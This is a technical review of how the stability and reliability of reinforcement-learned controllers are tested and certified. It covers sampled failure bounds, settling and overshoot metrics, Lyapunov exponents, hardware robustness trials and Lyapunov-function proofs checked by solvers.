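Monga and Moehlis tested learned controllers on 1,000 random starts for each of several systems, and every run reached its target. (The controllers learned from labelled examples instead of by reinforcement learning, but the statistics are the same.) Taken at face value, these results bound each failure rate at 0.3 per cent. But for the two-valley system, Monga and Moehlis kept enlarging the training set until the controller succeeded every time. Repeating a test until a controller passes makes it more likely to pass by luck, so the bound is valid only if the controller is tested on new random starts after its last change.

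Choosing the best of many controllers creates the same problem. Suppose 5,000 controllers each fail in 3 per cent of runs. About 240 of them would get through 100 test runs without a failure, and the evaluator could easily mistake them for reliable ones.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. If the pendulum's 8,000 random starts all succeed, the failure rate over the full velocity range is below 0.04 per cent. Suppose that in use the pendulum always starts with a velocity between −1 and 1. Only an eighth of the test starts were in that band, and in the worst case all possible failures are there, so its bound is eight times higher, at 0.3 per cent. Testing only within the band would give a bound of 0.04 per cent there but no bound for faster starts.

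### Settling, overshoot and rise time

Control engineers describe a single run with a few standard measures. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, use four of them in a simulated task where a drone raises and lowers one end of a beam to bring a ball to a target position. They trained a policy on episodes of up to 5 seconds and tested it on 1,000 episodes of 10 seconds. For comparison, they tuned PID controllers under three limits on the drone's vertical speed. PID controllers respond to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

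A run was a success if the ball ended within 10 millimetres of the target. The settling time is how long the ball takes to come within 20 millimetres of the target and stay there. The first-entry time is how long it takes to first come within that distance, even if it later leaves.

| Controller | Success | Final error (mm) | First entry (s) | Settling time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 100% | 1.3 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
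| PID, up to 0.1 m/s | 100% | 1.9 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| PID, up to 0.3 m/s | 61% | 9.5 | 1.11 | 3.51 |
| PID, up to 0.5 m/s | 14% | 30.3 | 0.95 | 9.98 |

The PID controller with the loosest limit reaches the target zone first but hardly ever settles there. Even its 14 per cent success rate probably arises because the ball sometimes happens to be near the target when success is measured. A ball that swings steadily 48 millimetres to either side of the target has an average error of 30 millimetres and is within 10 millimetres of the target 13 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the reported ones. A success criterion should therefore cover a period of time instead of one instant.

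The slowest PID controller succeeded in every run, but its commands to the drone oscillated rapidly. Measures of the ball's position don't show this, so the commands are worth recording too. The learned policy's success rate depended on its inputs, and was 2 per cent when Liu and Huang gave it only the three error signals that the PID controllers use and no speed limit.

Signal temporal logic turns such requirements into formulas that a computer can check on every run. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain its two most useful operators: "always" requires a condition to hold throughout a time interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment in the interval. Settling combines them. For a 100-second pendulum run, the formula might be

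eventually within 10 seconds, always for the next 90 seconds: |θ| < 0.05.

Each formula also assigns a run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For |θ| < 0.05 at a single moment, the robustness is 0.05 − |θ|. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval and "eventually" takes the largest. A run that settles within 10 seconds and then never leans more than 0.03 has a robustness of at least 0.02. The search for failures can shift the starting states in whatever direction lowers the robustness.

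Singh and Saha point out a drawback of the standard definition. When a formula joins several requirements with "and", its score is the lowest of their individual scores, so changes in the others have no effect on it. An evaluator learns more by reporting each requirement's score separately.

Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, did so for controllers of a small simulated quadcopter's rotation rates. After each step change in the commanded rate, they measured:

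- the overshoot, which had to stay below 10 per cent of the step for the first 0.25 seconds
- the offset, which had to stay below 5 per cent of the step for the next 0.25 seconds
- the rise time, until the rate first came within 5 per cent of the command

Over 100 test episodes, the best controller trained with SAC met the offset limit after 99.5 per cent of the changes and the overshoot limit after 96.6 per cent. The better of two PID controllers met the overshoot limit after every change but the offset limit after only 0.5 per cent of them. It responded so slowly that it was still about 20 per cent short of the command on average, which is also why it never overshot.

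The team repeated the test without retraining. Wind gusts of up to 10 metres per second made little difference to the SAC controller, but with one motor limited to as little as 80 per cent of its power, it met the offset limit only 82 per cent of the time. A new controller trained with such motor faults did no better, at 79 per cent. In a search of about 5,000 controllers, only 9 met the full specification.

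These formulas cover the half second after each change. They give good evidence of how quickly and accurately the quadcopter responds, but detecting a slow drift would require a longer interval.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The maximal Lyapunov exponent describes the long-run behaviour of the loop. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent belongs to one starting state and a fixed number of steps T, so an evaluator can compute it at every grid point and draw a map. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate it as follows:

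1. Run the loop for T steps from the starting state and from a neighbour at a small distance h along each state variable.
2. Subtract the first run's final state from each neighbour's, divide by h, and write the results as the columns of a matrix J.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. Its square root is the largest factor by which the loop has stretched a small displacement.
4. Take the logarithm of that factor and divide by T.

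For a system with one state variable, two trajectories that start 0.01 apart and end 0.001 apart after 20 steps give an exponent of −0.115. If they end 2 apart, the exponent is 0.265. Ridges of high values on the map show where trajectories from neighbouring starting states diverge.

A ridge often marks the boundary of a region of attraction, but not always. A pendulum policy may swing up to the left from one start and to the right from a nearby one, so the two runs separate for a while but both end upright. The evaluator therefore has to compare the ridges with a map of where the runs finish.

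Nasir and Zenati find where runs finish by simulating from many random starts and counting the final states in each grid cell. Their basic score is the total count at the significant peaks outside the goal, divided by the count at the goal's peak. Runs that are only passing through can also create a peak, so a refined score restarts the simulation from each peak and counts only the fraction of runs that never reach the goal. In a maze with a U-shaped trap, the basic score was 1.23 and the refined score was 0.07, so most of the runs at those peaks were still heading to the goal.

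In a test of the method on a SAC policy for the Gymnasium pendulum, the final states formed a single tight peak at upright, and both scores were zero. If the exponent never exceeds σ in a convex region, two runs that start in that region are guaranteed to be at most e^(σT) times as far apart after T steps as they were at the start. Within a circle of radius 1.60 around upright, the largest exponent over 20 steps was 0.7158. To guarantee that two runs end within 0.05 of each other, this bound therefore requires them to start within 0.05 × e^(−14.3), or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

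That distance is far too small to be useful, and the exponent is doubtful. It implies that the loop stretches some displacements by a factor of about 1.6 million in 20 steps, or one second. Over that time, the velocity limit of 8 keeps two neighbouring runs within about 23 units of each other in angle and velocity combined. A finite-difference calculation could therefore show so much stretching only if the runs started about 0.00001 apart, and a grid that fine would have tens of billions of points in the circle. The exponent may be a rate per second instead of per step, in which case the permitted distance would be about 0.024, a much more practical guarantee.

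Under either reading, the guarantee compares two runs at one moment and doesn't show that either of them settles. A smaller circle might be more informative, because if every exponent in it were negative, any two runs that started there would be closer together after T steps.

### Systems with more than two state variables

A grid with 20 values per variable has 400 points for the pendulum, 160,000 for a pole on a cart and about 26 billion for a system with eight variables. A flat plot also has to leave out most of the eight variables.

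Nasir and Zenati's lunar lander has eight variables, but they varied only its starting horizontal and vertical position. Every run began with zero velocity and zero tilt. Many runs ended in loops away from the landing pad. Both scores were 3.90, so the peaks elsewhere outweighed the one at the goal. This is evidence that the policy is faulty when the lander starts motionless, but it doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary landings. Nasir and Zenati describe the method as a way to find flaws that rewards don't reveal, but they don't report this policy's return.

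*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates regions of attraction for a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables. The first 5,000 random starts, simulated for 40 seconds each, were too sparse for a reliable estimate. Further samples came from increasingly large neighbourhoods around the successful starts, for a total of 80,979. A controller trained on a model of the laboratory equipment had a much larger region of attraction than one trained on a simplified model.

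The results appear as six scatter plots, one for each pair of variables. In one plot, a start that succeeds and a start that fails can occupy the same spot because they differ only in the other two variables. A solid patch of successes therefore doesn't guarantee that every start in it works. The share of failures is also not an estimate of the failure rate, because the sampling concentrated on successful areas.

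*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* includes phase portraits of robots trained with its ALAC algorithm. Each portrait shows the angle and velocity of one joint over 20 trials, with a band showing how much the trials vary. The paper also uses t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In the t-SNE plots, the final states gather at a point or on a circle, which the paper presents as a sign of a stable equilibrium or limit cycle.

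The pictures are only weak evidence for that interpretation. One joint can settle while others keep moving, and the two-armed space robot has 54 observed variables. A band showing the variation across runs can also hide one bad run. And t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so a slow drift and a state at rest can produce similar clusters. Measuring the distance between the full state and its target over time would be a direct check, and it works in any number of dimensions.

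The same paper disturbs the actions at random every 50 steps and compares the algorithms by their costs. ALAC had the lowest cost at every size of disturbance, but this doesn't show whether each run returned to its target between disturbances.

### Disturbances and real hardware

A 2024 robotics competition tested learned controllers more systematically. The controllers had to swing up and balance a two-link pendulum with a motor on only one joint, the elbow in the "acrobot" version and the shoulder in the "pendubot" version. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's six simulated robustness tests, which covered wrong model parameters, noisy velocity readings, noisy torque, a sluggish motor, delayed measurements and random pushes. The organisers raised the severity in 21 steps, used 50 random patterns of pushes,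 and scored each test by the share of successful swing-ups.

A controller can pass one of these tests and do worse on another. The pendubot policy in *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic Tackling IROS'24 Competition "AI Olympics with RealAIGym"* (2024) succeeded at every level of velocity noise but at only 81 per cent of the delay levels. An average over all six tests would hide such a weakness.

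Four teams then ran their controllers on the real machine, with ten trials per version and unannounced pushes:

| Method | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.77 | 7 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 | 0.91 | 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 | 0.79 | 2 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 | 0.61 | 10 |

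On the acrobot, the method with the worst simulated score, 0.24, was the only one to succeed every time on hardware. But its team had trained the hardware policy on data from the real machine, so the simulated score was for a different policy. The EvolSAC team could not attend and didn't adjust its controller on site. The table shows that a controller can score well in six varied tests and still fail almost completely on hardware, because the tests varied only effects that the simulator already contained. Given the differences in how the teams prepared, it doesn't show that simulated robustness is useless.

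Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The success criterion was also loose. It only required the tip of the pendulum to be above a certain height after ten seconds, so a pendulum that was still swinging could pass. Wiebe and colleagues give the height as 0.45 centimetres, but it must be 0.45 metres, because the links are half a metre long in total. A straight pendulum leaning 25 degrees would reach that height.

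### Instability slower than the test

No finite run can rule out an instability that is slow enough. Suppose that under some policy for the Gymnasium pendulum, deviations from upright grow by 0.05 per cent a step. A run that comes within half a degree of upright is still only 1.4 degrees away 2,000 steps later, so it is inside the 3-degree tolerance and counts as converged. It leaves the tolerance after about 3,600 steps, or three minutes. Starting the pendulum further from upright might expose the growth sooner, and so would comparing the deviation at several times during the run.

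More runs don't solve this problem. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, adding runs of any length reduces the sampling error of an average. Only longer runs narrow the gap between the average over the first T steps and the long-run average.

If the closed loop is smooth, an evaluator can test stability near an equilibrium without the long wait. The matrix J from the finite-time exponents, computed at the equilibrium for a single step, describes how the loop changes small displacements. If all its eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. In the slow example the largest eigenvalue is 1.0005, so the calculation reveals the instability without a three-minute run, provided it is accurate enough to distinguish 1.0005 from 1. The eigenvalues describe the loop's behaviour only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and they do not give the size of that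 neighbourhood.

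## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V can prove that runs converge to an equilibrium and show how far from it they can start. If V falls at every step throughout a region, a short argument covers infinitely many starting states and all future time.

### One argument for every start

Suppose V meets the conditions for a Lyapunov function in a bounded region X. Let S be the set of states in X where V is at most c. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, add one condition for systems that move in steps: every state outside X that a single step from X can reach must have a V above c. If V and the closed loop are continuous, the proof then goes as follows:

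1. Take any run that starts in S. After one step V is lower, so it is still below c. The new state can't be outside X, where V would be above c, so it is in S. The same reasoning applies to every later step, and the run never leaves S.
2. V keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If the limit were positive, the run would stay a fixed distance away from the target. In that part of S, V falls by at least some fixed amount d per step, so after c/d steps it would be negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the run converges to the target.
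3. For any tolerance ε, a low enough level of V encloses a set that fits within ε of the target. Runs that start in this smaller set stay in it, which is what Lyapunov's definition of stability requires.

These steps hold wherever in S the run starts, so S lies inside the region of attraction, which may be much larger.

A run can leave X even if V falls throughout it. Suppose the closed loop moves (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₂, 0), V = x₁² + 4x₂², and X is the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. V falls everywhere in X except at the origin. But a run from (0, 0.9) goes to (1.35, 0). V drops from 3.24 to 1.82, yet the state is now outside X, where the actuator might saturate and the formula might no longer hold. The lowest value of V outside X is 1, so the proof covers only the ellipse where V is below 1, which takes up 39 per cent of X.

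### Why the value function needs help

The value function J from a trained critic is a natural starting point for V. But if J discounts future costs, it can increase from one step to the next in states where the immediate cost is low and later costs are large.

The Gymnasium pendulum has such states. When it is at rest 30 degrees from upright, its motor is too weak to hold it there. The cost of the current step is only 0.27, but the pendulum has to fall through the bottom and come up on the other side, so the total discounted cost J is roughly 100. With γ = 0.99, J at the next step is (100 − 0.27)/0.99, or about 100.7. J therefore rises even though the policy may be doing the right thing.

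A learned J also has approximation errors. It may not be zero at the target, and it may have small dips and bumps that the true value function lacks.

### A decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues deal with these problems by adding a correction to the value function and by relaxing the condition that V must fall at every step. Write V₀ for the current value of V and V₁, V₂, … for its values at the following states. A generalised Lyapunov function must satisfy

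(σ₁V₁ + σ₂V₂ + … + σ_M V_M) / M < V₀

everywhere except at the target. The weights σ can't be negative, must average at least 1, and may depend on the state. With M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, this is the ordinary condition.

Since the weighted average of the next M values of V is below V₀, at least one of those values must be below V₀. Repeating the argument from that step gives a sequence of falling values at most M steps apart. V may rise between these steps, but a run can't stray far in M steps if small changes in the state have limited effects on the next state.

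For example, suppose a loop moves (x₁, x₂) to (1.2x₂, 0.5x₁), and V = x₁² + x₂². From (0, 1), V rises from 1 to 1.44 and then falls to 0.36, so the one-step condition fails. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of 1.44 and 0.36 is 0.576, which is below the starting value of 1, and the multi-step condition holds.

The relaxed condition makes a suitable function easier to find, because a simple V can pass the multi-step test even when it fails the one-step test. It doesn't make any more systems stable. In this example, V₀ + 0.8V₁ is an ordinary Lyapunov function, which falls from 2.15 to 1.73 and then 0.77 along the same run.

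#### The doubling system again

Long and colleagues compare the two conditions on the doubling system, whose optimal controller is stable for every γ above 1/3. A one-step test from Postoyan and colleagues, which also adds a correction to J, proves stability only for γ above 0.809.

This gap comes from loose bounds. The test replaces J by the larger undiscounted cost, 4.236x², and counts only the x² part of the step cost. It then guarantees a decrease if

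4.236(1 − γ)/γ < 1,

which gives 0.809. The correction doesn't help here, and the best bound comes from making it vanishingly small. The value function itself works for every γ above 1/3, as it did in the tests of de Brusse and colleagues. The advantage of the looser test is that it covers a whole range of γ without the optimal policy for each one.

For two steps, Long and colleagues report a threshold of 0.623, with weights of 1.54 and 0.46, and they find that the threshold approaches 1/3 as M grows. However, the theorem they print for these results is faulty because one matrix in the condition for the later steps has the opposite sign from the one the proof needs. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the doubling system meets the theorem's conditions for every γ above about 0.21, even though x grows by 8 per cent a step at γ = 0.3. The loop is stable for every γ above 0.623, but the printed theorem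 doesn't prove it. The fault affects only this test for linear systems, not the general argument about M steps.

### Tests on trained policies

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues build V from three parts:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01|x|².

J is the learned value function, φ is a new neural network, and the last term keeps V positive away from the target. A second network chooses the M weights for each state. Both networks are trained by simulating M steps of the fixed policy from many random states and penalising every case in which the weighted average exceeds 98 per cent of the current V. This requires a simulator but not the system's equations.

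They then sampled new states and counted how many met the condition:

| Task | Policies | M | States tested | Condition met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum swing-up | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

TD-MPC is the predecessor of TD-MPC2. For the pendulum, 15 steps last 0.75 seconds, long enough for a falling pendulum to complete part of its low-reward swing. This test covers the whole state space, while earlier proofs for torque-limited pendulums covered only small regions around the upright position. Training the two networks took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole.

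The cart-pole row has no PPO policy because the trained one failed to stabilise the system from some starting states. No function could meet the condition everywhere for such a policy. Long and colleagues don't report how many sampled states would have violated the condition. That number would have shown whether the test can catch a bad controller.

Meeting the condition at every sampled state is strong evidence, but not proof. If 10,000 random states show no violation, the rule of 3/n gives 95 per cent confidence that the condition fails on at most 0.03 per cent of the state space. A much smaller share can matter if, for example, the policy has a false resting point and the condition fails only within 0.01 of it. That disc covers about three millionths of the pendulum's state space, so 10,000 random states would miss it 97 per cent of the time, even though runs from a much larger area could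 end there.

The test also excludes a ball around the target, because learned policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. A cart rocking slowly a few tenths of a metre to either side could stay inside the larger ball, so the result doesn't show that the cart comes to rest.

### How a solver checks every state

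To turn such evidence into a proof, a solver has to check the condition at every state in a continuous region. It takes the condition, the boundaries of the region, the weights of the policy and Lyapunov networks, and formulas for the dynamics, and searches for a state in the region that violates the condition. If it proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate of stability.

Solvers work with boxes of states instead of single points. Take the system from the gain-margin example again, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the one-neuron policy u = −0.5 tanh(3x), and let V = x². The solver has to show that x(k+1)² is smaller than x(k)². For each box, it computes the range of possible actions and from that the range of possible next states:

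| Box for x(k) | Range for x(k+1) | Largest x(k+1)² | Smallest x(k)² | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.353 to 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.01 | undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.153 to 0.142 | 0.023 | 0.09 | proved |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.258 to 0.154 | 0.067 | 0.01 | undecided |

The first box is undecided because the calculation treats x and u as independent, so it combines x = 0.5 with the weak push that the policy gives only at x = 0.1. The solver halves the box and repeats the calculation. After four halvings, it has proved the condition on the whole range with five boxes, the smallest next to 0.1.

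dReal, a general solver for logical formulas about real numbers, works in this way. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe how it keeps splitting a box until it has either proved the condition there or reached a minimum width. In the second case, it returns the small box as a possible violation.

α,β-CROWN is a verifier designed for neural networks. It encloses each curved function between two straight lines, which keeps the action tied to the state. In the example, suitable lines put x(k+1) between −0.089 and 0.048 over the whole range from 0.1 to 0.5. Since x(k) is at least 0.1, one box is enough.

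In a third method, Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells, represent each neuron by an on-off variable, and use an optimiser to find an upper bound on the change in V within each cell. A negative bound proves the condition for that cell.

#### The gap around the target

All these methods have trouble near the equilibrium. In a box that contains x = 0, the smallest x(k)² is zero, so no positive upper bound on x(k+1)² is small enough to prove a decrease. Splitting the box always leaves a smaller box that contains zero.

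Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and acknowledge that the result can at best give practical stability, not asymptotic stability. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, leave out a low level set of V instead. They study continuous-time systems, in which a run can't jump over a boundary, so a run that enters the excluded set can't leave it.

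Hu and colleagues try to close the gap with a second proof. They linearise the loop at the equilibrium, check its eigenvalues, and compute how far the linear approximation can be trusted, which depends on how strongly the loop curves. This part of the certificate relies on sampling, because they estimate the curvature from its largest value at sampled states in the excluded ball. The proof also depends on the curvature somewhat outside that ball. In one of their examples, the excluded ball has a radius of 0.04 and the second proof allows up to 0.062, so the proof would fail if the true curvature were more than about 54 per cent above the estimate.

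#### What a failed check provides

If the solver finds a counterexample, a state where V actually rises, the designer can add it to the training data, retrain and check again. Most methods repeat this cycle until no counterexamples remain. To save time, they usually search first with a quick method that moves states in the direction that makes V rise most, and run the solver only when that search finds none. Li and colleagues found that the cycle needs to start with a controller that almost works already. Otherwise, new counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

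A controller may be stable even if the Lyapunov condition has a counterexample, because V may be badly chosen. The returned box may also contain no violation at all if the bounds were too loose. Simulating the closed loop from the counterexample helps to distinguish these cases. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a controller that can't be certified as safe, meaning that it avoids forbidden states, may still be safe.

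Kresse and colleagues use the failed check to repair the controller. A car that is about to hit an obstacle may have been going too fast several steps earlier, so their method works backwards until it finds a point where a different action would have been safe. It then changes the controller only in the affected parts of the state space, which avoids the new faults that retraining can introduce.

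### Certified regions

Long and colleagues also trained small controllers together with Lyapunov functions and had α,β-CROWN check them. They fixed the weights σ in advance, because checking weights that vary with the state is still too hard for current solvers. The sizes of the certified regions were:

| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
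| Car following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's certified region doubles between M = 1 and M = 3, while the other two regions grow by about 10 per cent. Each entry has its own controller, trained for that value of M, so the growth may come partly from better controllers. Verification takes longer with more steps, because the solver has to bound every intermediate state and check that it stays inside the region.

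These proofs don't apply to the policies in the sampled tests. The certified controllers have only eight neurons per layer, and their pendulum is much easier to control than the one in those tests. Its motor is about eight times as strong as gravity, so it can lift the pendulum straight up without first swinging it back and forth.

The size of a certified region also depends on the form of V and on how far out the designer checks. Ledesma Martin and Pauli show this on the same pendulum and car models. They compare a plain quadratic V with a PLNet, a network whose output is guaranteed to lie between two quadratic bowls. After certifying an initial square, they check successive rings around it, without retraining, until a ring fails. The average areas over five runs were:

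| System | V | Initial region | After adding rings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 |
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 |
| Car | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Car | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 |

For the pendulum, the PLNet with an ordinary one-step condition gives a larger initial region than Long and colleagues' three-step condition, but for the car it gives a smaller one. Adding rings made the pendulum's regions five to six times larger without changing the controller. A small certified region is therefore weak evidence that the true region of attraction is small.

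#### Aiming for the whole region of attraction

Li and colleagues try to find a function whose level sets fill the true region of attraction. They rely on a theorem by Zubov, which adds two requirements to a Lyapunov function W. It must approach 1 at the boundary of the region, and along every run it must satisfy

dW/dt = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. The region where W is below 1 is then exactly the region of attraction.

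For dx/dt = −x + x³, every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 converges to zero, and every trajectory that starts below −1 or above 1 diverges. The function W = x² meets Zubov's conditions with Ψ = 2x², and it reaches 1 exactly at −1 and 1.

Such a W is a rescaled value function. One construction adds up the distance from the target, or a power of it, over an endless run without a discount, and then compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1. Runs that never settle have an infinite total and get W = 1. An undiscounted value function with the right cost therefore determines the whole region of attraction. Li and colleagues learn W with a form of the Bellman equation, so they don't have to simulate every run to the end.

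They also choose the training states carefully. In their cart-pole example, the final certified region fills less than 1 per cent of the training box, so almost all randomly chosen states would lie outside it. Their method takes one batch of states from inside the current estimate of this region and one from outside, and it enlarges the training box when successful runs leave it.

The regions Li and colleagues find have between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those found by earlier methods. In six dimensions, a region needs to be only 7.3 times as wide in every direction to have 150,000 times the volume. They also extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time systems, where it was between 40 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal on the systems they could verify.

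### How far certificates reach

Certificates for two-variable systems are now quick to produce. Ledesma Martin and Pauli needed one to six minutes on average to train and verify a controller with 177 parameters, using 14 parallel processes on a desktop computer. Of 60 runs, 59 produced a certificate within the 15-minute limit.

Larger systems are much harder to certify. The six-variable drone is the largest of these systems for which a solver has certified a neural controller. *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Zou et al., 2025) finds explicit formulas for Lyapunov functions of systems with up to ten state variables. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) describes certificates for complex systems as difficult to learn and even more difficult to verify, and proposes composing them from simpler ones.

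Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* why better software alone may not be enough. Checking even a single decision of a network with on-off neurons is NP-hard, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially. Tools for checking single decisions are still fairly mature. For whole runs, they identify scale as the main bottleneck, and researchers don't yet have standard benchmarks for comparing their methods.

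#### The need for a model

A solver can't check a system without a mathematical description of it. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real machines differ from their models and change over time. This assumption excludes many of the systems designers use reinforcement learning for.

Hu and colleagues relax the assumption by fitting the model to data. The designer lists the terms that may appear in the equations, such as x₁x₃, and the data determine their coefficients. They certified controllers for two systems with three state variables each, using 300 measurements for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and 50 for an iron ball held up by a magnet. The certified regions are small. The Lorenz controller is certified at most for starting states with each variable between −1 and 1, whereas the uncontrolled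 motion ranges over tens of units.

If the measurements are noisy, many models fit them. Hu and colleagues give a stricter condition that proves stability for all of these models, provided the designer knows a bound on the noise. If the true equations contain a term that isn't on the list, the proof doesn't apply.

A certificate can still hold despite some model error if V falls by a clear margin. In the one-neuron example, the current state is at least 0.1 from zero and the next state is at most 0.089 from zero, so V would still fall if the model's prediction were wrong by less than 0.011.

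#### Do partial certificates help?

Long and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't applied their method to humanoids or dexterous robot hands. A simulated humanoid has more than 40 state variables, and halving the range of each one once would produce over a trillion boxes. Its velocity also changes abruptly when its feet strike the ground, and its target is a gait instead of a resting state. It is fair to object that certificates are missing for the machines on which learned controllers are most impressive.

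A partial certificate is still useful for smaller machines. The drone's certified region with M = 3 fills only about 4 per cent of the six-dimensional box that the solver searched, but a box of the same volume would be 59 per cent as wide in every direction. For every start in that region, the proof covers all future time, so it rules out even instabilities too slow for any test run to reveal. A computer on the drone can evaluate V at each step to check whether the current state is in the region. It could then use a high-scoring but uncertified policy outside the region and switch to the certified controller inside it. The guarantee would hold from the switch onwards, to the extent that the model is accurate.

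This defence doesn't extend to humanoids, since none of these works certifies a region of any size for them. A proof for a simplified humanoid with a few state variables would apply only to the simplified model, and the designer would still have to show that the real robot follows it closely enough. Choosing controllers that are easier to verify may help. Kresse and colleagues use controllers made of Boolean circuits, which earlier work found comparable to ordinary networks on a simulated humanoid. So far, they have verified and repaired these controllers only on three smaller tasks: cruise control, docking and steering a car.
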